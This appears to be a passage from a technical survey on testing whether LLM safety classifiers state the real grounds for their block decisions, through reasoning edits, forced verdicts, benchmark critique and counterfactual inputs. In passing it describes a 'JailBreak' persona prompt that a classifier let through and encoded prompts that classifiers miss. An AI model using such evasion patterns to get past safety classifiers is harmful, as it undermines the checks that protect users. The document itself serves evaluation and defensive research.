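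Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a more ordinary method that trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, scored even higher on consistency. With the 7B guard it reached 9.65 on requests, against 9.36 for ConsisGuard, but its F1 was lower (80.69 against 81.58). Wang and colleagues regard the DPO gain as surface-level, because it did less to bring the internal vectors into line. They may be right, but the gap in consistency is too small to support much of an argument either way. The consistency score of the 7B model before training varies by more than that between two of the paper's tables (8.02 and 8.39), even though the F1 scores are identical.

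The score calls for caution for two more reasons. First, the same measure selects the training examples and grades the result, so part of the improvement may come from learning to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that people need to check its scores further. Second, an average doesn't show how common contradictions are. A mean of about 8.8 could come from outputs that all score close to 9, or from a guard that contradicts itself once in ten times (scoring 1) and averages 9.7 on the rest.

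A count by people is more useful, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* provides one for its guard, ARBITER. ARBITER writes the strongest case that a request is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, then a deliberation that chooses between them. It then gives a single word naming the winner, followed by the final label. Two annotators read 200 outputs. One found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in 85.5% of them, and the other found agreement in 85.0%. The named winner agreed with the final label in 99.5%. When the deliberation and the final label disagree, the mismatch therefore nearly always arises between the deliberation and the named winner.

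The paper doesn't separate the other 15% into deliberations that openly contradict the verdict and ones that never take a side. The training deliberations were limited to 40 tokens, so some of ARBITER's may stop before reaching a conclusion. Either way, a reader who had only the deliberation could not have worked out the verdict in about one output in seven.

### Asking a model to stand by its reasons

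A tester can show the model a reason and have the model judge whether it is good enough. *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) did this with four general-purpose models, three from the Llama family (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and Ministral-8B. It used 1,024 texts from each of five datasets of toxic writing, including social media posts and machine-written text. The paper uses "human-aligned faithfulness" to mean closeness to how an ideally rational person would argue, which differs from the sense of faithfulness used here.

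In the first of the test's three stages, the model classifies a text as toxic or non-toxic and lists its reasons. It then receives the text and the list in a fresh conversation and checks whether the list needs more reasons, either from the text or from outside knowledge. Finally, it assesses each reason separately. If it classified the text as toxic, each reason should be sufficient alone, because one serious fault makes a text toxic. If it classified the text as non-toxic, every reason should be necessary, because each rules out a different fault.

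Six metrics cover the stages. Two measure how relevant and how varied the original reasons are, two measure how much the model adds from the text and from outside it, and the last two measure the sufficiency and necessity of single reasons. The sufficiency score, for example, is

$$\text{RS} = w \cdot c \cdot (1 - I)$$

Here $w$ is 1 if the model's answer to whether the reason is enough is yes, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it is no. The model's confidence in that answer is $c$, computed from its token probabilities, and $I$ measures the model's confidence in any extra reasons and how new they are.

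The models did fairly well at the first stage and much worse afterwards. Llama-70B rated its full list sufficient in roughly 90% of cases or more. Llama-8B's answers often described its list as complete and then added more reasons. Ministral-8B rated its list sufficient only three times across all five datasets. On the sufficiency of single reasons, Llama-8B averaged 0.36, Llama-70B about 0.10, and the other two less than 0.05. Many answers from the two weakest models didn't address the question. For instance, when asked whether a list needed outside context, a model would label the text toxic and give more reasons.

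Some of this is a fault of the test. The prompt asks whether any additional reason is required and then tells the model to provide any it has identified, so a model that answers "no" and adds a reason may just be following instructions. People could also disagree about whether one rude word is enough to make a text toxic. Mothilal and colleagues note that they had no benchmark for validating their metrics. The irrelevant answers are harder to attribute to the test, but they came mostly from small models released in 2024, and Llama-70B gave almost none.

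The study is still a good reason not to ask a guard to confirm its reasons. All four models could produce relevant reasons for a verdict, but three gave unreliable answers when asked afterwards whether those reasons were enough. The answer to a follow-up question is also generated text, and its connection to the original decision is just as uncertain.

### A reason written to fit the verdict always passes

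Decision entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the reason, but not how the classifier reached the verdict. If the word "kill" alone triggered the block on the Python question, the verdict would still follow from the claim that the user seeks to harm a living being. It would follow just as well if the classifier blocked messages by their length or another irrelevant feature, because a model that already has the verdict can write a reason that entails it.

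Mothilal and colleagues likewise consider self-consistency in general necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, because the model's weights may implement a different process from the one the explanation describes.

Like GuardReasoner, ConsisGuard was trained on reasons written to fit a known label, and the set was filtered to favour those that best supported the label. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) used a similar procedure in *Safety Through Reasoning* for a set of guards built at NVIDIA. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each exchange with its correct label and asked it to explain why the label applied. They read 100 of the results and found that the reasoning often mentioned the supplied label, so they added a filter to catch this. The filter makes sense for training, since the guard won't have the label when it runs, but it also removes the clearest sign that the reasoning came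 after the answer.

A judge can even score an invented reason higher than an honest one. The instructions for ConsisGuard's entailment judge deduct three points for overgeneralising, and their example is a verdict of "harmful" based on a single neutral word. If a guard blocked the Python question because of "kill" and gave that as its reason, that reason would lose those points. An invented reason about a threatened animal might not lose them, although the judge also receives the question and could detect the mismatch.

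A match between the written reason and the verdict is little evidence that the verdict rests on the reason, but a mismatch is informative. If a reason-first guard writes that a request is harmless and then blocks it, its verdict did not follow the written reasoning in that case. An operator can easily count such cases over thousands of logged decisions, and should count under-enforcement and over-enforcement separately instead of averaging them into one score. It is better to hide the verdict from whoever judges what the reasoning supports, because a judge who knows the verdict can usually find some support for it in the text.

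### Editing the reasoning before the verdict

A stronger test changes the reasoning and lets the classifier finish. This is possible with any reason-first guard that the tester can run, or with a service that lets the caller supply the start of the output. The tester replaces the guard's own reasoning $r$ with an altered version $r'$ and measures how far the probability of the original verdict falls:

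$$\Delta = p(v \mid x, r) - p(v \mid x, r')$$

Lanham and colleagues (2023) set out the standard versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the final answer changed. They used general-purpose models and multiple-choice questions. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks, and larger models often depended on it less.

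Suppose a reason-first guard blocks the Python question after writing: "The user wants to kill a python. A python is a living animal. Instructions for killing it would cause harm." The edits could look like this:

| Edit | What the guard now continues from | Verdict to expect if it rests on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Only the first sentence | "Unsafe", with less confidence |
| Corrupt | "Python is a programming language, and killing a process stops a program." | "Safe" |
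| Reword | The same three claims in other words | "Unsafe", as before |
| Swap | The guard's reasoning about a harmless cake recipe | "Safe" |
| Filler | A row of dots | Whatever the guard returns without reasoning |

If the guard still blocks the question after the corrupted version, the claim about a living animal was not needed for the verdict, and the word "kill" in the question becomes the most likely cause. If the verdict changes to "safe", the text did affect it, but this doesn't explain why the guard took Python for a snake. The word "kill" may have caused that mistake.

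These tests are easy to misread because many guards end their reasoning with a sentence such as "this request is harmful". A guard that copies its verdict from that sentence will react strongly to swapped reasoning even if the argument before it has no effect. The tester should therefore edit the argument and remove the concluding sentence, or edit the two separately and compare the results.

Verdicts also vary by chance. When Sreedhar and colleagues ran one of their guards four times on each training example, it got 15% of the examples wrong at least once. A tester has to know how often the verdict changes when nothing is edited before attributing a change to an edit.

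Swapping in reasoning that is plainly about a different request, such as one for cake recipes, can also mislead the tester, because a guard may ignore that text and yet rely on its own reasoning in normal use. A better test uses borderline requests that the guard labels "safe" on some runs and "unsafe" on others. The tester can then move the reasoning from a "safe" run into an "unsafe" one, or the reverse, so that the swapped text is about the right request and in the guard's own style.

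Testers can also change the model instead of the text. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget the content of a reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. This avoids giving the model strange text, but takes more work and requires access to the weights.

The papers on ConsisGuard and ARBITER report no test in which someone edits the guard's written reasoning and reruns the verdict. This gap is notable because the test needs no new data and both guards write their reasoning before the verdict.

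#### Swapping hidden reasoning

The closest experiment on a safety classifier alters hidden reasoning instead of text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard called LR-GUARD, trained to imitate ARBITER without writing out its reasoning. After the request, the guard processes 32 special tokens: 8 for the safe case, 8 for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. The hidden states of these tokens replace the written reasoning, and the guard then gives its verdict.

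For each test request, Islam and colleagues replaced the hidden states at all 32 positions, in every layer, with those from another request of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. The guard's confidence in the correct answer generally fell when the other request had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label.

The experiment shows that these hidden states influence the verdict, but the second result suggests that much of what they contribute is a general signal of "safe" or "unsafe". If the guard were relying on an argument about the particular request, states from a different request should have hurt it, even with a matching label. Instead they helped, perhaps because some of the original states came from requests the guard was getting wrong. The paper charts the average changes in confidence but not how often the verdict changed.

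None of this is evidence that the explanations people read give the real grounds of the verdict. A separate component writes them when asked, after the verdict, and nothing it writes goes back into the decision. It learned to reproduce the text that ARBITER, the teacher, had written for the same request. Its training also adjusts LR-GUARD's hidden states to make them easier to turn into that text, an adjustment that REALGUARD's design prevents. A close match with ARBITER's reasoning therefore shows that the component imitates the teacher well, but whether its explanations match LR-GUARD's own grounds is still untested.

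### Removing the written reasoning altogether

The bluntest edit is to delete the reasoning and ask for the verdict alone. Sreedhar and colleagues trained several versions of an 8B guard, including a dual-mode version in which a marker at the start of the prompt turns the reasoning on or off. They tested all of them on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, which the guards received only when they ran:

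| Training of the 8B guard | Reasoning when tested | F1, safety benchmarks | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | About 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence reasoning | About 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Dual-mode | Off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual-mode | On | 0.846 | 0.868 |

The last two rows are the most useful because they come from the same network. Neither turning the reasoning off nor shortening it from about fifteen sentences to one changed average accuracy on the safety benchmarks. So for ordinary safety judgements, most of a long stated reason is not needed to reach the verdict.

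On custom policies, reasoning did raise the dual-mode guard's average score, by 0.013. The whole gain came from the CoSA benchmark, where the score rose from 0.832 to 0.865. On DynaGuard, the other benchmark, it fell slightly, from 0.877 to 0.870. CoSA includes policies that contradict the usual rules, such as allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The guard's training isn't enough for these cases, and it has to apply the policy it is given, so it makes sense that writing out the steps would help. DynaGuard's policies overlap more with the guard's training.

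ARBITER also compared guards with and without reasoning. It trained guards on three datasets and tested each guard on all three. With ordinary training, a guard that wrote simple reasoning had a lower F1 than a guard without reasoning in all nine combinations of training and test dataset. In the worst case, it scored 52.61 against 81.25. A different training method, which gives the label more weight relative to the long reasoning text, put the reasoning guard ahead in seven of the nine. But ARBITER did not test the new method on a guard without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the weighting rather than the reasoning.

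Average accuracy is only indirect evidence about any single verdict. Two modes with the same F1 may disagree on many requests, with each getting some right that the other gets wrong. An operator with a dual-mode guard can learn more by running both modes on each request and listing the requests where the verdict changes. Either the written reasoning or chance caused those changes, and a few reruns would show which. Where the verdict stays the same, the operator has no evidence that the guard needed the reasoning to reach it, though the reasoning may still have contributed when it was present.

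### Forcing the opposite verdict

If a guard writes its verdict before its reason, the tester can change the verdict and see whether the reason changes too. When the guard would have begun with "unsafe", the tester enters "safe" as its first word and lets it continue. For the Python question, a guard that had written about harm to a living being might now write that the user is asking a routine programming question. Both explanations would be fluent and fit their verdicts.

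In that case the explanation depends mainly on the label that precedes it. A reader who finds it convincing has learned little about whether the verdict is right, because the guard would have written an equally convincing explanation for the opposite verdict. Some guards may still describe a request as dangerous when forced to start from "safe". Such an explanation carries information about the request that the forced label did not suppress, which would count in the guard's favour.

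A tester can measure this by collecting the natural and the forced explanation for a few hundred requests, removing any mention of the verdict, and asking people who can't see the requests which of the two is the guard's real explanation. If they are right about half the time, they can't tell from the text alone when an explanation justifies a verdict the guard did not reach. The sample should include clear cases as well as borderline ones, since there may be a good argument for either verdict on a borderline request.

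A guard that can write convincing explanations for both verdicts may still describe its grounds correctly when its verdict isn't forced. The test measures how strongly a convincing explanation counts as evidence of the guard's real grounds, but it can't show that any particular explanation is false. Guards such as ThinkGuard are likely to do poorly because they were trained to write critiques that matched labels already fixed. The papers on ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard report accuracy but not what these guards write after a forced verdict, although the experiment requires changing only the first few tokens of the output.

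## Checking the reason against the blocked text

A reviewer who has only the blocked text and the stated reason can still compare the two. The reviewer first looks in the text for every word or fact that the reason attributes to it, then asks whether the policy forbids what those words mean in context. In the example of the blocked Python question, the reason about a living being fails the first check. A reason that cites the word "kill" passes the first check because the word is in the question, but it fails the second because no sensible policy forbids stopping a program.

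If the reason contains exact quotations, a program can search the text for them. Someone who knows the policy has to judge whether the quoted words matter. That person should also read the text before reading the reason, decide which passage breaks the policy, and then check whether the reason includes it, because the quotations can be accurate even when the worst sentence is left out.

### What TRACE measured

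Wu and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale with TRACE, a benchmark of 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from a collection of harmful requests, many of them disguised, and the safe ones from real conversations with chatbots. Two ordinary chat models answered the prompts, as did a copy of each with its tendency to refuse removed. This produced 5,000 usable triples of prompt, reasoning and reply.

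Three other language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5) supplied the labels and quotations. The majority decided each label, and Wu and colleagues kept a quotation only if it came from a model in the majority and appeared word for word in the text. People then re-annotated 1,000 of the triples. Their labels agreed with the benchmark's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper gives no separate figure for how often people and models quoted the same passages.

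Wu and colleagues tested 18 classifiers, but only three families of them explain their verdicts: Alibaba's Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. For these, the paper reports how well the verdicts match the labels (F1) and how far the explanations overlap with the quoted evidence (TokenF1), both in per cent:

| Classifier | F1: prompt | F1: reasoning | F1: reply | TokenF1: prompt | TokenF1: reasoning | TokenF1: reply |
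|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus, 14B | 82.59 | 80.10 | 82.46 | 9.53 | 14.56 | 13.25 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 86.96 | 79.60 | 81.39 | 10.74 | 12.58 | 9.92 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 88.24 | 76.55 | 81.65 | 10.53 | 13.08 | 12.03 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 | 11.68 | 14.88 | 13.71 |

The way TokenF1 works casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' conclusion that classifiers struggle to extract the evidence for their judgements. Their conclusion would mean that YuFeng-XGuard-8B usually gets the verdict right but can hardly ever point to the words that justify it.

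### Why a long explanation cannot score well

Let $\hat e$ be the evidence that the classifier gives and $e$ the evidence that the annotators quoted. $T$ turns a text into a bag of tokens, which records how often each token occurs and ignores the order. The score for one item is

$$\text{TokenF1}(\hat e, e) = \frac{2\,|T(\hat e) \cap T(e)|}{|T(\hat e)| + |T(e)|}$$

and the benchmark reports the average over all items. Every token the classifier writes adds to the denominator, whether or not it matches anything.

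Suppose the annotators quoted 15 tokens and the classifier wrote an explanation of 235 tokens, the average length for YuFeng-XGuard-8B in the timings reported with REALGUARD. If the explanation contains all 15 evidence tokens, its score is $2 \times 15 / (235 + 15) = 30/250$, or 12%. No explanation of that length can do better. In general, an explanation of $n$ tokens can score at most $2m/(n+m)$ against a shorter quotation of $m$ tokens:

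| Length of the explanation | Highest possible score with 15 evidence tokens |
|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 100% |
| 30 tokens | 67% |
| 60 tokens | 40% |
| 120 tokens | 22% |
| 235 tokens | 12% |

This limit matters only if Wu and colleagues scored whole explanations, which they apparently did. Their formula treats the classifier's output as a label plus evidence, but the appendix describes comparing the classifiers' explanations with the annotated passages. It doesn't mention asking the classifiers for quotations or extracting quotations from what they wrote. The only prompt in the paper that requests exact quotes is for the annotators.

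A perfect explanation of ordinary length would score about 12%, so the low scores aren't evidence that the explanations miss the relevant words. The exact maximum score for TRACE is unknown because the paper doesn't report the length of the explanations or quotations.

The scores also aren't evidence that the explanations contain the relevant words. Common words such as "the" and "to" count as matches, so a 235-token explanation that shares only eight of them with the evidence scores 6.4% even if it mentions nothing relevant. Length also distorts the classifiers' ranking. If a classifier made the same point in 150 tokens instead of 235, its highest possible score would rise from 12% to 18%.

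Safe prompts may lower the averages further. The annotators' instructions allow an empty list of evidence when a prompt is safe, and every explanation scores zero against an empty list. But one of the paper's examples shows a safe prompt with a marked passage, so it is unclear how often annotators left the list empty.

A fairer test would be to ask each classifier for exact quotations and score only those. For existing explanations, a tester could measure the share of content words in the evidence that also appear in the explanation, then repeat the measurement using explanations of other requests. The second measurement would show how much of the match is due to chance and common vocabulary.

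#### What the failed examples show

The failures that Wu and colleagues print are more informative than the averages. In one, a prompt tells the model to become "JailBreak", a persona without moral limits, and asks which psychological strategies people misuse to intimidate others. YuFeng-XGuard-8B labels the prompt safe. Wu and colleagues count its explanation as a failure to recognise the unsafe passage, but the classifier found the passage and applied too lenient a standard to it. The explanation names the persona and mentions the attempt to get around safety rules. The reason it gives for the label is that the prompt makes no explicit request for harmful content.

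gpt-oss-safeguard made the opposite mistake on a harmless question about investment products, which it blocked as unqualified financial advice. Here too the explanation is about the right part of the text and applies the policy badly. In an example from Octopus, the verdict is correct but the explanation doesn't identify the evidence. An overlap score treats all three as the same kind of error, although a developer would have to fix them in different ways.

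Searching for words also fails when the harmful words are encoded. Some prompts in TRACE are in a cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, so a reviewer would have to decode them before checking anything. Classifiers also have trouble with these cases. For example, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 falls from 84.26% to 38.85% on reasoning that follows such prompts.

### Naming the right part of the policy

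A policy category is the shortest kind of reason, and its score doesn't depend on how long the explanation is. TRACE sorts its unsafe prompts into nine categories, such as hate speech, data privacy and cybersecurity. Of the classifiers that name a category, gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1 score, at 62.25%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 53.24%, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard 27.13% and PolyGuard-8B 16.63%.

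PolyGuard-8B also judged prompts most accurately of the 18 classifiers, with an F1 of 91.17%, so a classifier can be very good at deciding what to block even if it is very bad at naming the rule that a request breaks. Part of the gap may come from the categories. A request for a computer virus fits both "cybersecurity" and "crimes and illegal activities", and a classifier trained on a different list may sort requests differently.

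### Marking words alongside the verdict

Some guards mark words in the request, which avoids the problem of length and makes the reviewer's comparison much quicker. Islam and Surdeanu built one, the Lightweight Explainable Guardrail (LEG), in three sizes from 22 to 304 million parameters. It reads text but doesn't write any. For each token $i$, it computes a list of numbers $h_i$ that represents the token in its context. It then labels the whole prompt from a weighted sum of these lists, and labels each token from its own list:

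$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \hat y_{\text{prompt}} = \text{softmax}(W_p v + b_p), \qquad \hat y_i = \text{softmax}(W_t h_i + b_t)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and the network learns the weights $\alpha_i$ and the matrices $W_p$ and $W_t$ in training. The network computes the verdict and the word labels separately, without using either as an input to the other. Both depend on the same $h_i$, so they will often agree, but the design doesn't force them to, and a token can have a large weight in the verdict and still get the label "safe".

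Islam and Surdeanu needed training examples with the unsafe words marked, and used GPT-4o-mini to produce them. For each prompt, they asked the model once why it is considered safe and once why it is considered unsafe, each time also asking for the words responsible. They used the answers only if the model gave the correct label both times, even though one question assumed the wrong label, and they kept only the words that both answers listed. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", those words were "hack" and "steal personal data". Between 66% and 86% of the prompts in three datasets passed this filter.

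The filter sensibly removes answers that a leading question can sway. The remaining answers are GPT-4o-mini's labels of which words are unsafe, produced without any information about LEG. One person marked 50 prompts from each dataset for comparison and agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini (kappas between 0.44 and 0.55). Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

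The largest LEG model matched GPT-4o-mini's markings with an F1 of 79.60 on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, 75.83 on WildGuardMix and 65.99 on ToxicChat. Against the person's markings, it scored 66.11, 58.39 and 50.36 on the same three datasets.

Islam and Surdeanu also tried LIME and SHAP, two established methods that remove or hide words to estimate how much each one affected a classifier's output. They applied both to a version of the guard trained only on verdicts. Neither method scored above 46 on any dataset, which Islam and Surdeanu treat as a weakness of the methods. But LIME and SHAP are designed to find the words that influenced the classifier, and the score measures agreement with the words GPT-4o-mini marked as unsafe. If the classifier relied on other words, a method that correctly identified them would get a low score.

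#### Masking the marked words

To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu hid the words that LEG had marked as unsafe with the most confidence, then ran the guard again. These are the F1 scores for the verdicts of the largest model, trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word hidden | Two hidden | Three hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.75 | 66.11 | 50.31 | 37.80 |
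| WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 83.91 | 80.15 | 77.68 |
| ToxicChat | 79.76 | 70.94 | 63.23 | 56.84 |

The marked words clearly matter to the verdict on AEGIS2.0. The falling scores don't establish that the explanations are faithful, though the paper takes them as confirmation. It reports no comparison with hiding the same number of random words, so the drop may partly reflect damage to the sentence. Hiding "kill" in "How do I kill someone?" also removes the harmful request, so any competent guard should change its verdict, whatever it relied on before.

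On WildGuardMix, most verdicts stayed the same when all three marked words were hidden. The remaining text may have contained other unsafe words that led the guard to the same verdict, or the guard may have relied on something it didn't mark. The overall F1 score can't distinguish these possibilities, and it also combines correct blocks with mistaken ones. F1 rises when hiding a marked word reverses a mistaken block, even though the marked word explains the mistake in that case.

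LEG's error rate on *XSTest*, the suite of harmless prompts that look dangerous, depends heavily on its training data. The largest model wrongly blocked 22.0% of the harmless prompts when trained on AEGIS2.0 and 1.6% when trained on WildGuardMix. The versions without word labels blocked 33.6% and 6.4%, respectively. For the middle-sized model, word labels helped with one of the three training sets, made no difference with another and slightly worsened results with the third. XSTest has no word labels, so Islam and Surdeanu couldn't check which words LEG marked when it blocked a harmless prompt.

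Islam and colleagues later used the same word labels to train LR-GUARD, the guard with hidden reasoning. LR-GUARD lists the unsafe phrases after it gives its verdict, so they can't have affected it.

### Marking harmless phrases too

If a guard marks only unsafe words, a reviewer can't tell whether it missed a suspicious phrase or judged it harmless. *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a dataset of 6,011 prompts, about half of them safe. Its markings cover 14 kinds of harmful content, six kinds of target and a "harmless" category for phrases that only look dangerous. The paper gives "How do I kill a Python process?" as an example of a doubtful prompt. In a similar question, the annotators mark "kill the lights" and label it harmless.

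People marked the first 1,000 prompts by hand. A language model then proposed markings for the rest, and people corrected them. About 12% of the dataset consists of paraphrases that another model wrote to fill out rare categories.

Piano and colleagues trained four language models to return a label and a list of marked phrases. To score a phrase, they divided the number of tokens it shared with the annotated phrase by the number of tokens that appeared in either, and counted a match if the result was at least 0.5. A model that marked only "kill" where the annotators had marked "kill a Python process" would share one word out of four, score 0.25, and be counted as missing the phrase.

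The best of the trained models, Gemma2-9B, found the annotated phrases with an F1 of 0.84, or 0.77 if the category also had to be right. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger general-purpose model that had seen only a few examples of the task, scored 0.64 and 0.44. These results are far above the 10–15% in TRACE, but the datasets differ and Gemma2-9B had special training. The scoring here also compares phrases with phrases, so a guard does not lose points for writing a full sentence around them.

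Training on the harmless phrases seems to reduce false alarms. On a test of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Gemma2-9B allowed 82% after the full training, 64% when the markings of harmless phrases were left out, and 68% when it learned from labels alone. In the paper's main results, the fully trained model allowed 75%, so the gain may be smaller than this comparison suggests. For Mistral-7B, marking the harmless phrases added only one percentage point.

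Piano and colleagues also report a faithfulness score of 2.89 out of 3, from seven people who rated the phrases that Gemma2-9B marked in 100 malicious prompts. The raters judged whether the phrases together justify the classification. This tests plausibility, and the study didn't include an experiment that hid or changed the marked phrases.

#### A rule that turns phrases into a verdict

Two smaller models in the same study, NuNER-Zero and GLiNER, mark phrases as harmful or harmless but don't give a verdict. A simple rule then classifies the prompt as unsafe if the model marked at least one phrase harmful, and as safe otherwise. The marked phrases therefore determine the verdict. When the system blocks a prompt with only one phrase marked harmful, a reviewer knows that it would have allowed the prompt without that marking.

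The rule reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary prompts. On AEGIS, both models reach an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the trained Gemma2-9B. The rule reduces accuracy much more on prompts that disguise their intent, where the two models score 0.49 and 0.56 and Gemma2-9B scores 0.79. The rule also does not show why the model marked a phrase as harmful.

### When the reason has to repeat something offensive

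Some harmful texts contain no harmful words to highlight. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) give the example of a joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it. The joke relies on a stereotype about race and unemployment. A useful explanation has to state that stereotype, but automatic graders tend to give lower scores to explanations that do.

Vecchi and colleagues built SBIC-Explain, a set of 370,788 explanations of 30,899 social media posts. Four language models each explained every post three times. The first time they saw only the post, the second time they also saw whether people had found it offensive, and the third time they also saw human notes on the targeted group and the stereotype.

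People who ranked the explanations of 200 posts slightly preferred those written with more information. For offensive posts, they ranked the version with the stereotype above the version with only the label 59% of the time. Two reward models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it, scored the version with the stereotype higher in only 28% and 23% of cases across the dataset. The figure was 11% when the four language models acted as judges, although tied scores may partly explain that. Explanations with the offensive content cleaned up received rewards 37% higher on average.

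Vecchi and colleagues then trained their own grader, HARM, which preferred the version with the stereotype in 79% of cases. Since they trained it to prefer that version, the result shows that the bias can be corrected, but it doesn't show that HARM's judgments of explanations match people's.

General-purpose models wrote these explanations, not safety classifiers in use, and some of the models had been given the answer. The finding still matters for anyone who uses an automatic grader to choose training examples for a guard. A grader that rewards clean language will score "this post contains inappropriate content" above a sentence that names the slur and the group it insults. A guard trained on the chosen examples would learn to give reasons that reviewers can't check against the text.

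### Agreement with a person is not evidence of cause

Comparing a reason with the evidence a person would choose tests whether the reason is plausible, not whether it is faithful. An experiment on general-purpose models shows how much the two can differ. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) had four models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and news articles by whether they showed signs of forced labour. The models then listed the words that supported their answers. At first they listed about 80% of the words in a review, while people had marked about 30%, so the researchers had to limit the number of words.

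Brandl and Eberle compared the models' words with those that people had marked and with those selected by a method that traces the answer back through the network to the input. On English reviews, three of the four models agreed fairly well with people (kappas of 0.53 to 0.60). The tracing method's words hardly agreed with people's choices. Yet hiding each of the three selections in turn lowered the probability of the correct answer by a similar amount.

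The tracing method also showed that the most influential words were often in the instructions, such as the definition of a category, rather than in the text being judged. The same may be true of a guard that reads a policy along with each request, and a reviewer who searches only the request would miss those words.

Suppose a guard blocks "Write a message threatening my landlord" and marks "threatening my landlord" as the reason. Any reviewer would mark the same words, and the reason passes every check in this section. But the guard might still have reacted only to the word "landlord", and nobody could tell without testing whether it also blocks a friendly message to the landlord.

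## Changing the input to find the real grounds

In a *counterfactual test*, the tester changes one feature of the input and checks whether the verdict changes, as when the guard is sent a friendly message to the landlord instead of a threatening one. If the guard blocks the friendly message too, the threat wasn't necessary for it to block the first one. The test doesn't require access to the classifier's internals, and unlike editing the reason, it works whether the guard writes its reason before or after the verdict.

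### How to run the test

1. List the features that the reason names, then the features it leaves out. The second list might include a single word, the language or dialect, a mention of a religion, the length of the message, or something the user wrote earlier. Known mistakes are a good source of suspects. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked at examples from a toxicity classifier and found that its false alarms tended to rest on one isolated trigger word.

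2. Change one feature at a time and keep the sentence natural. Replacing a word usually works better than deleting it, because "How do I a Python process?" is a strange input in its own right.

3. Record the probability of "unsafe" for each version. With an open model, the tester can compute it from the scores $z$ that the model gives to its two possible labels, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) do in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*:

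$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If a service returns only a verdict, the tester can run each version of the input many times and measure how often it is blocked. A guard that writes its reasons before its verdict needs repeated runs even if the service returns probabilities, because the label's probability depends on the reasoning written in that run.

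4. Compare the changes with the reason. A feature that the reason presents as decisive should have a large effect, and a feature that it leaves out should have little or none.

In the running example, a guard blocks "How do I kill a Python process?" and states that the user seeks to harm a living being. Suppose the tester gets these probabilities, which are invented:

| Question | Probability of "unsafe" | Change |
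|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.90 | |
| How do I stop a Python process? | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| How do I kill a Chrome process? | 0.88 | −0.02 |

(Chrome is a web browser. It is a better choice here than Firefox, whose name contains an animal.)

The stated reason also predicts the large drop for "stop", because stopping an animal does not harm it, so only the Chrome version can distinguish between the explanations. If the guard had blocked the question because it took Python for a snake, replacing Python with a web browser should have lowered the probability to about 0.05. The probability fell by only 0.02. The supposed living being made almost no difference to the verdict, so the stated reason does not explain it.

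The guard's explanation for the edited question is also worth reading. If the guard blocks the Chrome version and its explanation is now that the user wants to damage a computer system, the explanation has changed to suit the new target while the verdict has stayed the same.

The tester still doesn't know why "kill" matters. Replacing it with "terminate", "end" and "close" would show whether the guard reacts to that one word or to anything with a violent sense. "How do I end the life of my neighbour's python?" keeps the harm but drops the word. If the guard allows it, the guard is missing a harmful request, which is more serious than blocking a harmless one. *XSTest* supplies some ready-made edits. *aiXamine* (2025) lists its version of the Python question beside the unsafe contrast "How can I kill a person?" Comparing the guard's decisions on the two would show whether it distinguishes between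 targets at all.

At least one edit should be a rewording that ought to change nothing, such as replacing "How do I" with "How can I". If that edit moves the probability of "unsafe" by 0.10, a change of 0.02 from another edit is not evidence that the other edit mattered. Guards also often give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where a real effect can look tiny. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is less than one percentage point, but the odds of "unsafe" drop from 999:1 to 99:1. Comparing the odds as well as the probabilities helps reveal such effects.

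Developers can also use such edits in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose training data pairs each category of harmful request with harmless requests that share its topic and much of its vocabulary but have a legitimate purpose. This should make the guard less likely to learn to block requests because of a keyword. But the guard could instead learn to react to the words that express the legitimate purpose, so a tester should try editing those too.

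### What guards did with a blank reply

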